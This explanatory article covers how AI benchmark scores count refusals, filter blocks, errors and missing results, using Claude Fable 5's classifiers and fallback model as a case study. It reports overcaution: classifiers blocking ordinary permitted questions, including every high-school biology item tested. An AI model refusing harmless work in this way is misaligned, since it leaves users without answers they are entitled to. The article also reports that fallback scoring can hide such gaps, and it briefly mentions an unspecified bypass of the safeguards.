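# How AI evaluation scores represent refusals, missing results and out-of-scope questions

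## What can happen to a test question, and what does the score record?

An AI evaluation gives an AI model a set of questions or tasks and turns the results into numbers. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and customers and governments use them to decide how far to trust it. In most evaluations of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT), software sends the questions, collects the replies and computes an average. Sometimes a question gets no answer because the model declines, a safety filter intervenes or the connection fails. The software still has to record a result, and very often it records a zero, the same score a wrong answer gets.

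### From item to average

An evaluation is made up of items, each a single question or task. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, uses the term "test item", while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "task".

Suppose an evaluator asks a model which protein on the surface of human cells the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 attaches to when it enters them. The answer key lists ACE2. Software sends the question, usually with instructions for formatting the answer, and the model returns a response. This attempt is called a trial, and evaluators often run several trials per question because responses vary.

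A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then assigns an outcome or a score to the response. For a short factual question, a few lines of code that search the response for "ACE2" may be enough. Longer answers need judgment, so evaluators often give them to another language model with a written marking scheme.

Inspect, a program for running evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), illustrates the remaining steps. The grader attaches a label to the response, and Inspect converts the label to a number, called the item score. The default values, given in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, are 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct, 0 for incorrect and 0 for no answer. The figure that people quote is the mean of the item scores.

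According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's default averaging converts the "no answer" label to 0.0 before it computes any summary figure, so readers of the summary can't tell a missing answer from a wrong one.

### Nine endings for one question

An item's outcome is what happens when the evaluator gives it to a model, before anyone turns the result into a number. A non-answer is any outcome without a gradable answer, whatever the cause. The ACE2 question has at least nine possible outcomes, and seven of them are non-answers.

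| Outcome | Who or what caused it | The model's knowledge | Its willingness to answer | Reliability of the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The model | Good evidence, short of a lucky guess | Willing | Worked |
| Wrong answer | The model | Evidence of a gap | Willing | Worked |
| Abstention | The model | Weak evidence of a gap; a guess might have been right | Unwilling to guess | Worked |
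| Refusal by the model | The model | No evidence | Unwilling | Worked |
| Block by a separate filter | The filter | No evidence | No evidence on the model; the product as a whole declines | Worked as its maker intended |
| Empty or cut-off reply | The model, or the evaluator's settings | Little or none | Unclear | Unclear |
| Service error | The provider, the network or the evaluator's code | No evidence | No evidence | Failed |
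| Item never run | The evaluator's software or budget | No evidence | No evidence | At most indirect, if an earlier failure halted the run |
| Item does not apply | The design of the test | No meaning | No meaning | No meaning |

Even the first two rows are not clear-cut. A model that replies "CD4" has confused the coronavirus with HIV, which is a real error. But a grader that only searches for "ACE2" will also mark "angiotensin-converting enzyme 2" wrong, although that is ACE2's full name.

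An abstention is a reply in which the model says that it does not know or is not sure enough to answer, such as "I'm not certain which protein it is." In a refusal, the model, or a filter around it, declines to answer on grounds of policy or safety, as in "I can't discuss how viruses infect cells." Many authors use the words interchangeably despite this difference in the reason for not answering. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on personalising AI models, does so explicitly.

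A refusal may also come from outside the model. Several Claude models run with safety classifiers, which are automated checks that can stop a request. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) describe a biology check that covers lab methods and molecular mechanisms, and acknowledge that harmless technical work sometimes triggers the model's safeguards. The ACE2 question concerns a molecular mechanism, so such a check could conceivably stop it, even though the answer is in ordinary textbooks.

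What the evaluator's software then receives does not look like a failure. In the format that Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out, the reply arrives with the code for a successful request, a stop reason of "refusal", a category such as "bio", and no text at all. Software that watches only for errors will miss it, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns. A refusal that the model writes itself normally arrives as ordinary text, according to the same page. (Bricken and colleagues instead write that both kinds carry the "refusal" stop reason, so evaluators would do well to check.)

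An evaluator can get around a block with a fallback, in which a second model answers the items that the first one refuses. The evaluator may then get "ACE2", and the grader will mark it right, but the answer came from the second model. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect therefore logs which model produced each reply. On Anthropic's service, only a decision by the safety classifier triggers the fallback; an overloaded server does not. If the second model is overloaded, the evaluator gets the original refusal back, so that refusal is due partly to policy and partly to a lack of capacity.

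Empty and cut-off replies are the hardest to trace to a cause. Evaluators set a maximum length for each reply, and a model that reasons at length can hit the limit before it gives the answer, "ACE2". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate stop reason for replies cut off this way. The same page describes cases where Claude treats its turn as complete and returns an empty reply, typically after using a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. A common cause is the way the user's software lays out the messages, and the empty reply doesn't show what the model knows about virology.

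A service error occurs when, for example, a request exceeds a rate limit or the provider's server fails. An error code doesn't always mean a service error, though, because Anthropic also returns one when a request fails its checks on input or copyright, and it counts that as a type of refusal. Grading can also fail. If the model answers "ACE2" and the language model grading it produces an unreadable verdict, Inspect leaves the item unscored, but if the tested model's answer lacks the required format, Inspect marks it incorrect.

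A question can also fail to reach the model. By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error, so if question 12 times out and the ACE2 question is number 300, the model never receives the ACE2 question.

Last, an item or metric is out of scope when it does not apply to the case, so any score would be meaningless. If a test set mixes biology with programming, for example, a grader that runs code cannot score a question about viruses, and UK AISI advises creating no score entry for it. An item can also be excluded because it is faulty. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing examinations for health professions, left 93 questions out of every average because the health ministry had withdrawn them or had published no single usable answer.

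### Measured and unmeasured

A test question is unmeasured when its outcome gives no evidence about the quality the evaluator wants to score. The same outcome can be evidence about one quality but not another, and most disputes about non-answers arise from this.

Many evaluations treat an abstention and a service error alike. When a model replies that it is not sure, the trial has worked and the evaluator has observed the model's behaviour. The test designer must then decide how much credit that behaviour earns. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a paper on factual reasoning, treats "insufficient evidence" as a valid answer and scores it item by item. The answer counts as right when the model could not have learned the fact from its training data (because the item concerns an invented entity, for example) and as wrong for real-world facts that the training data could cover. Someone testing a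 medical assistant might score abstentions quite differently, and examining the reply more closely would not show which scoring was right.

The service error leaves the evaluator with no behaviour to score. A timeout reveals nothing about the model's knowledge of biology, so entering a zero amounts to reporting an observation that nobody made.

A refusal is solid evidence of whether a model is willing to answer a question, but no evidence of whether it knows the answer. A model could write "I can't discuss how viruses infect cells" whether or not it knew that the answer was ACE2. The NAAIMES guide asks evaluators to document whether a model's safeguards were on or off, and says that someone who wants the upper bound of a capability may need to rework the prompts to reduce refusals. Reworking prompts for that purpose makes sense only if a refusal can hide a capability that the model has.

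A hospital choosing between two products cares whether a reply arrives at all, so for that purpose a timeout is valid evidence of poor service. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice questions with no correct option, applies two rules to completed replies from which the software cannot read a choice. It counts them as wrong when calculating ordinary accuracy. It excludes them from its measures of how models behave when every option is wrong, on the grounds that they reflect the model's grasp of the format or the reliability of the software.

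Some evaluators prefer a single strict rule. Xun and colleagues, for example, score refusals, unreadable answers, timeouts and missing results all as incorrect. They reason that a licensing examination tests whether the candidate produced the right answer, that every model's score should have the same denominator, and that a model should not improve its score by skipping hard questions. These are good reasons for marking refusals and abstentions as incorrect, provided that readers take the score to mean "answered correctly when asked" and not "knew the answer". They are weaker for a fault in the provider's data centre, because a model cannot cause one to avoid a hard question, so the main reason left is to keep the denominator fixed. Some timeouts, however, happen because the model reasons for too long. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), which tests AI agents on hospital records, treats breakdowns differently.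 If the infrastructure or the grader fails and the problem persists, the software raises an error rather than giving the agent a zero.

### What a bare 0 can stand for

The average depends on how non-answers are treated. The zero-filled average is the mean over all items, with every non-answer counted as zero. The valid-only average is the mean over only the items with a gradable answer, and coverage is the share of items that have one. A model that gives gradable answers to 80 of 100 items and gets 60 right has a zero-filled average of 60%, a valid-only average of 75% and coverage of 80%.

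In a zero-filled average, a 0 can represent almost any of the outcomes in the table above. UK AISI notes that a refused item typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), a language for writing benchmarks, stores an empty value for a crash or a malformed output but still counts each as 0 in the average. Even a correct answer can score 0 if the evaluator's grader labels it "pass", because Inspect's default settings do not recognise that word and convert it to 0.0.

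Zero can also be a correct answer. An agent that searches hospital records for patients with a rare condition may correctly report none. *EHR-RobustGym* distinguishes a count of zero that the records support from the marker that means the records cannot answer the question.

All this assumes that a higher score is better. Microsoft's *Float-Scale Scorers*, part of the documentation for its PyRIT testing software, describes graders that return a number between 0 and 1 for how much of something, such as harmful content or misinformation, a reply contains. On that scale, 0 is the best possible score. The refusal that counted as a failure in biology now gets a perfect score, and so does an empty reply. If the evaluator's script records every missing result as 0, a model that was offline for the whole test also gets a perfect safety score.

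## What happened when Claude Fable 5 refused benchmark questions?

In June 2026, several evaluators had to decide what to record when one of the strongest models they had tested would not answer. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of vetted partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Fable 5 has classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and some that look like attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the release, also lists building advanced language models as a blocked area.

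After a block, Anthropic's own apps switch to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and tell the user. Programs that use the API, Anthropic's interface for software, get a refusal unless the developer has turned on this fallback. Most evaluators use the API, so they had to choose whether to turn it on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched models automatically but noted the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who read just the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

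Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, but that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate was often much higher on benchmarks.

### The launch scores

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, had access before the release and ran Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on. Together, the two models scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and ranked first, about 5 points ahead of the best model from another developer. The fallback was used on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

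On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten tests and a set of very hard expert questions, the combination scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the tasks as the fallback. If it did about as well on those as on the rest of the exam, it supplied roughly 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would have led without it. The same estimate doesn't work for the whole index, because the 8% fallback rate pools ten quite different tests.

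Vals AI, another independent tester, also turned the fallback on because the API refused many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares the two. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

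If both GPQA scores come from the same runs, Fable 5 refused between about 75 and 88 of the 198 questions. The higher score, 93.18%, equals 184.5 correct answers, and the lower, 55.56%, equals 110. (The half question suggests that Vals AI averaged more than one run.) The difference is the roughly 75 questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 refused at least that many. It can't have refused more than 88, because it got 110 right by itself. Fable 5 therefore refused 38% to 44% of the questions and got 89% to 100% of the others right. It ranked 94th mainly because of the classifiers, not because it was weak at science.

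GPQA Diamond must have had little or no weight in the index, which fell by only 0.22 points. Vals AI's page for Fable 5 lists 22 benchmark results, and if the index had weighted all 22 equally, GPQA's fall alone would have lowered it by 1.7 points. On the tasks that did count, either the classifiers seldom fired or Opus 4.8 seldom improved the result when they did. The stable index is somewhat reassuring for a law firm whose work resembles those tasks, but not for a biology department.

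Agents' Last Exam, which gives AI agents long jobs with checkable results, separated the work of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers fired on about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall, against 24.0% overall for GPT-5.5. A 35% share of diverted tasks would give an overall rate of 21.0%, so the evaluators presumably used a different weighting or selection of tasks. Comparing models on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone is fair in that every model faces the same work, but Fable 5's classifiers determined which tasks those were.

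The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract puzzles, has no official result for Claude Fable 5. It declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic requires all prompts and outputs to be retained for 30 days, and the foundation would not hand over its private questions. Scoring the missing result as zero would be misleading, because it has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

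### ProgramBench and the system card

The most extreme result was on ProgramBench, where an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5 refused all 200 tasks, scored zero and still topped the ranking.

The refusals are credible because Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers block the benchmark's core task, and a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100%. The first-place ranking is harder to believe. Machine Heart does not explain how a model that completed no tasks could lead, and neither article quotes the makers of ProgramBench about it. This is a guess, but the leading score may have come from a run with the fallback on, in which case Opus 4.8 did all of the work.

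Anthropic itself published no ProgramBench score for Fable 5. It reported 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8, after dropping 34 tasks on which the original program failed too many checks. So the same underlying model can score zero or around 90% on this benchmark, depending on whether the classifiers are on.

Anthropic ran its own tests of offensive hacking on Fable 5 in a mode that blocks requests outright. The company reported that the model made no progress, which was the result Anthropic wanted from these tests.

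The system card's summary table has a column for each model, but most rows give a score for only one, and only four give scores for both. Only Mythos 5 has scores for biology, health, advanced mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, while only Fable 5 has scores for several office and coding tests. The GPQA Diamond score of 94.1% in a later chapter belongs to Mythos 5, which the public can't use, so it is wrong to quote it for Fable 5.

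The scores reported for Fable 5 include answers from its fallback model, Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding through a command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of its 445 trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary programming repairs, the two configurations scored half a point apart.

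The first version of the safeguard on building language models altered the model's capabilities while it was active, and according to Machine Heart, users got no notice. Anthropic had replaced it with a visible fallback by June 11. Some earlier tests may also include answers that the safeguard made worse, which evaluators could not have logged because they would have looked like ordinary answers.

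### Blocks on harmless questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test of the launch version, shows how broad the biology filter was. The tester used Claude Code to send the model 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam.

| Subject | Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
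| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

Claude Fable 5 was given 120 questions, and 43 were blocked, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is too few for precise rates, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 15 were blocked in one subject. Every block arrived as an error message, which a carelessly written script would have logged as a service error.

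On June 12 Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. Ben's Bites reported in *Bye bye Fable* that Anthropic did so because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them after someone found a way around the safeguards. API access returned on July 1.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran Fable 5 on eight biomedical benchmarks and logged each refusal as a separate outcome. Refusal rates ranged from 8.0% to 99.4% across the benchmarks. None of the 1,945 refusals fell back to Opus 4.8 for an answer, which fits Anthropic's rule that API users have to turn that fallback on.

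Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It scored 79.7% when refusals were counted as wrong, the lowest of four models. It scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, while the other three models scored between 94.3% and 96.0% on the whole set. The refused questions were mostly easy. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models, which is strong evidence that the refusals did not reflect gaps in knowledge.

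Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on the questions it answers. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their data, because the other models' scores include questions that Fable 5 refused. A like-for-like comparison would rescore all four models on only the questions that Fable 5 answered.

Okonkwo and colleagues' results on RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, show that a valid-only average can be based on very few answers. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and gave only six gradable answers. After the researchers reworded the prompt to remove its clinical role-play, the model answered another 104 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 39.4% of them. The other models scored 20.9% to 27.7% on the full set with the original prompt. The researchers warn against concluding that Fable 5 is better, since nobody knows whether those 104 cases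 were typical.

### New filters, different scores

Fable 5 returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier and scored lower on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a score of 65.5% in June. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports 54.8% for the re-released version, with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked prompts. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from system logs and similar data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The model's score on a separate test of professional office work barely changed.

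Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flags more harmless debugging requests that then go to a weaker model for diagnosis. This explanation doesn't support Mercor's suggestion that the new version itself struggles with diagnosis.

In August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Flagged requests now went to the newer Opus 5. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Biology scores from June and late August are therefore scores for quite different products with the same name.

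Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Artificial Analysis (2026) again used the fallback, gave the model 66 on its index and reported that the fallback produced about 4% of output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). This figure isn't directly comparable with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks, because one long task can use as many tokens as hundreds of short ones. The original Fable 5 scored 62 on the September list, down from 64.9, apparently because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the component tests.

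Vals AI's launch note, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), reports scores both with fallback help allowed and with fallback-assisted tasks counted as failures. Counting them as failures lowers the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 85.02% to 79.03% and the overall index from 67.87% to 66.85%. The biggest drop is on SRE Bench, where a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks and the score falls from 22.90% (60 tasks solved) to 10.69% (28 solved). Fable 5.1 solved those 28 from the 67 tasks it handled alone, so the same run has a valid-only average of about 42%.

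The October results in Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeBench*, look at first like a big improvement between versions. Their 1,632 tasks ask a model to predict how a piece of software, a game or another environment will respond to an action, and they score refusals as failures. Fable 5 got 7.29% and Fable 5.1 got 21.63%. But Fable 5 had refused 1,309 tasks and Fable 5.1 only 668. On the tasks each one answered, the scores are 36.8% and 36.6%. Almost all of the apparent progress came from fewer refusals. (Equal percentages don't prove equal ability either, because Fable 5.1 answered about three times as many tasks, and they may have been harder or easier.)

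Biology remained difficult to measure with Fable 5.1. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, got answers from the model on only 7 of 100 tasks in its TxBench-PP benchmark. The model refused nearly everything about pathogens but nothing about laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish, so the answered tasks were not a random sample. LatchBio therefore found it hard to compare the model numerically with Opus 5.

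The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software through which an agent receives its task and uses tools. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Any published refusal rate therefore describes a model in a particular set-up.

Anthropic still routes many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries sent to Fable 5.2, the current version, to less capable models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Two customers can now send the same question to the same model and get different outcomes, depending on their verification status.

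### What each figure measures

GPQA Diamond has a published or derivable figure for every treatment.

| Treatment | Score | What it describes | Who answered the blocked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback on | 93.18% (Vals AI) | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 as one product | Opus 4.8 |
| Refusals count as failures | 55.56% (Vals AI) | Fable 5 with no fallback | Nobody |
| Answered questions only | 89% to 100% (estimated from Vals AI's figures) | Fable 5 on what the classifiers let through | Nobody; the average omits them |
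| No classifiers | 94.1% (Anthropic) | The underlying model, released as Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |

The argument for the fallback score is that people who use Anthropic's apps do get an answer, so recording a zero for a question that Opus 4.8 answered correctly would misrepresent what they receive. But the score also credits Fable 5 with another model's answers. On GPQA Diamond, a second model handled roughly 40% of the questions. A developer with a good enough substitute could block an entire subject without losing its place on a leaderboard.

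Counting refusals as failures suits a software developer who has not set up a fallback, since their program gets no answer when the model refuses. It also rewards Anthropic for fixing an overcautious filter. Under fallback scoring, the August update would barely change scores on any test where Opus does nearly as well as Fable. The main risk is that readers see 94th place on a science test and conclude that the model is bad at science, which the MedQA results contradict.

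A score for the underlying model is the right headline figure for someone who tracks how fast AI is advancing or wants to know what an attacker could do after getting past the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that ordinary customers can't buy that model. But Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions where no classifier fires, so the score is relevant to those customers too.

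For a public ranking, Vals AI's approach to Fable 5.1 is probably the best of these options. Vals AI led with the fallback score and named the fallback models. Next to that score, it printed the score with fallback-assisted tasks counted as failures, and the number of tasks affected. A reader can work out most of the rest from these figures, as the SRE Bench arithmetic shows.

None of these headline scores measures how well Fable 5 could answer questions on the blocked subjects. With the fallback on, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked questions, and without it there are no answers to grade. The Mythos 5 score comes closest because the underlying model is the same, but it averages all 198 questions, most of which were not blocked for Fable 5. A direct measurement would require someone with access to Mythos 5 to score it on only the questions Fable 5 refused.

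Tests confined to a blocked subject give a rough idea of what such a measurement might show. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Anthropic reports 46.1% for Mythos 5 and 40% for Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on all of those questions, it would score about 6 points below its underlying model, Mythos 5.

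## How does each way of counting non-answers change an average?

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 62 right. Model B gets 56 right out of the 70 it answers, refuses 20, and returns nothing for the last 10 because of service errors. Model A scores 62% under any rule for counting non-answers, because it answered every question. Model B can score 56%, 62% or 80%, so whether it beats model A depends on the rule.

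### Scoring model B

The zero-filled average divides B's 56 right answers by all 100 questions, which gives 56%. The valid-only average divides them by the 70 questions that B answered, which gives 80%. An evaluator may also count B's refusals as wrong but exclude the service errors, which gives 56 right out of 90, or 62.2%.

The evaluator can also report a range using worst-case bounds, which are the scores B would get if all unmeasured items had gone badly and if all had gone well. If the score is meant to show how many questions B is able to answer, all 30 non-answers are unmeasured, and the bounds are 56% and 86%. If it is meant to show how often B delivers a right answer, the 20 refusals are observed failures and only the 10 service errors are unmeasured, so the bounds narrow to 56% and 66%.

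| Treatment | B's score | What it implies about the 30 non-answers | Comparison with A's 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filled | 56% | B would have got none right | A leads by 6 points |
| Only errors dropped | 62.2% | None of the refused questions right, 62.2% of the others | Effectively a tie |
| Valid-only | 80% | B would have got 24 right | B leads by 18 points |
| Worst-case bounds | 56% to 86% | Anything from 0 to 30 right | Undecided |

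The 0.2-point lead in the second row is too small to show a real difference, because a score near 62% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points.

One formula connects the zero-filled score, the valid-only score and the bounds. Let C be coverage, V the valid-only average, and M the share of the unanswered questions that the model would have got right. Its score on the whole test would then have been

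C × V + (1 − C) × M.

Nobody has observed M. Zero-filling sets it to 0, and using the valid-only average to estimate the whole-test average sets it to V. The worst-case bounds come from setting M to 0 and then to 1, so they are always 1 − C apart, which is 30 points for model B.

The formula also shows that B ties with A if M is 20%, meaning B would get 6 of the 30 unanswered questions right, and ranks higher if M is above that. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing would get 25% of them right on average. On such a test, reading the zero-filled scores as evidence that A knows more assumes that B would do worse than chance on the questions it left unanswered.

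### When two models change places

When M is 0, the zero-filled average equals coverage times the valid-only average. For model B, this is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. A reader who has any two of these three figures can calculate the third.

Two models swap places between the valid-only and zero-filled rankings when one is more accurate on the questions it answers, but not by enough to make up for its lower coverage. B leads on the valid-only average and trails on the zero-filled one when V_B ÷ V_A is more than 1 but less than C_A ÷ C_B, where V is accuracy on answered questions and C is coverage. Here B's accuracy is 1.29 times A's (80 ÷ 62) and A's coverage is 1.43 times B's (100 ÷ 70), so they swap. At the same accuracy, B would match A's zero-filled average if its coverage rose to 77.5%.

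Even B's 18-point valid-only lead doesn't prove that B is better on the 70 questions it answered, because A's 62% covers all 100. If A got all 30 of B's unanswered questions wrong, it got 62 of the other 70 right, or 88.6%, which beats B. If A got all 30 right, it got only 32 of the other 70 right, or 45.7%. An evaluator who kept the result for each question can settle this by scoring A on the same 70.

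The identity makes sense only on a scale where 0 means failure. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) asks models to choose between two legitimate courses of action, and the score is the share of choices that fall on one side of a cultural divide. Entering a refusal as 0 would count it as a choice for the other side.

### Three patterns of missing data

Whether M is likely to be close to V depends on why the answers are missing. Statisticians distinguish three patterns.

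Data are missing completely at random if every item has the same chance of going missing, regardless of its content or how the model would have answered. A network fault that hits one request in ten at random comes close to this. The answered items are then a random sample of the test, so the valid-only average is a fair estimate for the whole test, though noisier than it would be with no items missing.

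Data are missing at random, given what is observed, if the chance of a gap depends only on things the evaluator has recorded. Suppose the evaluator ran all the biology questions on a day when the provider's servers were overloaded. Biology answers go missing more often, but among the biology questions, the ones the model would have got right are no more likely to vanish than the rest. (The name is confusing, because the gaps are not random in the everyday sense.)

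Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even among items with the same recorded characteristics. A limit on reply length can cause this. Hard problems tend to need longer reasoning, so the limit cuts off a larger share of the replies that would have been wrong than of those that would have been right.

Refusals usually belong in this last group. A safety filter reacts to a question's content, which also affects its difficulty. The evaluator may have recorded that a question is about virology, but probably not which detail triggered the filter, so refusal and difficulty can still be linked among virology questions. Refused questions can be harder or easier than the rest. A filter that stops requests for expert laboratory detail removes hard questions, which makes the valid-only average too high. But the MedQA questions that Fable 5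 refused were mostly easy for other models.

An evaluator can often rule out the first pattern by checking whether the gaps cluster by subject, length or difficulty. The other two are harder to tell apart, because the answers that would distinguish them are missing. The evaluator needs outside data, such as other models' results on the same questions or a run of the same model with its filter off.

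### Are safety refusals missing completely at random?

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, assume in one of their simulations that they are. Their paper applies item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that model i gets question j right is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), where x = a_j × θ_i + b_j. Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is how easy the question is, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. (This is the version with the paper's scaling parameter at its default of 1.)

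The method leaves missing results out of the fit. This is better than a plain valid-only average in one respect, because if a model skips questions that most other models fail, the fit can allow for their difficulty.

To test their method, Qu and colleagues simulated 1,000 models taking 1,000 questions and deleted up to 80% of the results. In one set of simulations they deleted results completely at random, on the grounds that slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals are all external to the model's ability. This is reasonable for rate limits, but refusals can be external to the model without being random, because whether a filter blocks a question depends on its content.

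The small test of Fable 5's launch filter is enough to reject the assumption, at least for filters that target topics. All 43 blocks were in four science subjects, and none of the 60 questions in the other four subjects was blocked. If each of the 120 questions had had the same 36% chance of being blocked, the probability of no blocks among those 60 would have been less than one in 100 billion.

Qu and colleagues also use safety mechanisms to motivate a different simulation, in which data are missing not at random, so they attribute two incompatible patterns of missing data to the same cause. They randomly choose some questions and delete every wrong answer to them. The method still recovers the models' ranking well, which suggests that the assumption about refusals does little harm to the paper's main results.

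That robustness may not hold for real refusals. When only right answers to a question remain, the method has almost nothing to rank models by, so the ranking presumably depends on the questions with no deleted answers. The deletion rule is also the same for every model, whereas real filters differ between models (Opus 4.8 answered all 120 of the questions above) and remove right answers as well as wrong ones.

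### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Reweighting corrects for gaps that depend on recorded features. Suppose 40 of the 100 questions in the example are about biology, all 20 of B's refusals are on biology questions, and service errors affect one question in ten in every subject. B then answers 16 biology questions and gets 8 right, or 50%. It answers 54 other questions and gets 48 right, or 89%.

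Biology makes up 40% of the test but only 23% of B's answers, so the valid-only average of 80% overstates B's performance. To correct this, the evaluator counts each answered biology question as 2.5 questions (40 ÷ 16) and each of the others as 1.11 (60 ÷ 54), which gives a weighted score of 73.3%. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each answer's weight is 1 divided by the probability that B answers a question of that kind.

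The corrected figure still relies on a guess that B would have got half of the 20 refused biology questions right, because it got half of the answered ones right. The score should be as low as 63.3% if the filter picked out questions that B would have failed, and as high as 83.3% if it picked out questions that B would have got right. Weighting by subject cannot narrow that range.

Reweighting also needs some answers in every group. Fable 5's launch filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, so no weighting could produce an estimate for that group. Having only a few answers is hardly better. On the rare-disease test, Fable 5 gave six gradable answers to 1,122 cases, so each answer would have to represent 187 cases.

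### MIRROR's result under four treatments

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested whether language models act on what they know about their own weaknesses, and recalculated one of the main results under several assumptions about missing data. In that experiment, 16 models worked on two-part tasks. Wang measured how often a model went ahead with a part in one of its weak subjects and got it wrong, both when models decided for themselves and when outside software handed such parts to someone or something else.

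API failures left 28% of the task parts without results. Wang checked whether the missing results were related to the model, subject, difficulty and similar features, and concluded that they were not missing completely at random.

| Treatment of missing results | Failure rate, model decides | Failure rate, outside control | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out (complete-case) | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
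| Counted as incorrect | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Reweighted | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Assumed not at random, "moderate" setting | Not given | Not given | 12.3% to 77.8% |

(The reductions are presumably averages of each model's own reduction, since the two mean rates in the first row imply 70.7%. In the paper's discussion of limitations, the complete-case figure is 73.5% and the figure with missing results as incorrect is 55.9%.)

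Counting gaps as failures nearly doubled the lower failure rate but raised the higher one by only 6 points. Most of the parts counted in the higher rate had already failed, so it had less room to rise. Whenever an evaluator compares two conditions with the same share of gaps, counting those gaps as failures shrinks the difference between their failure rates.

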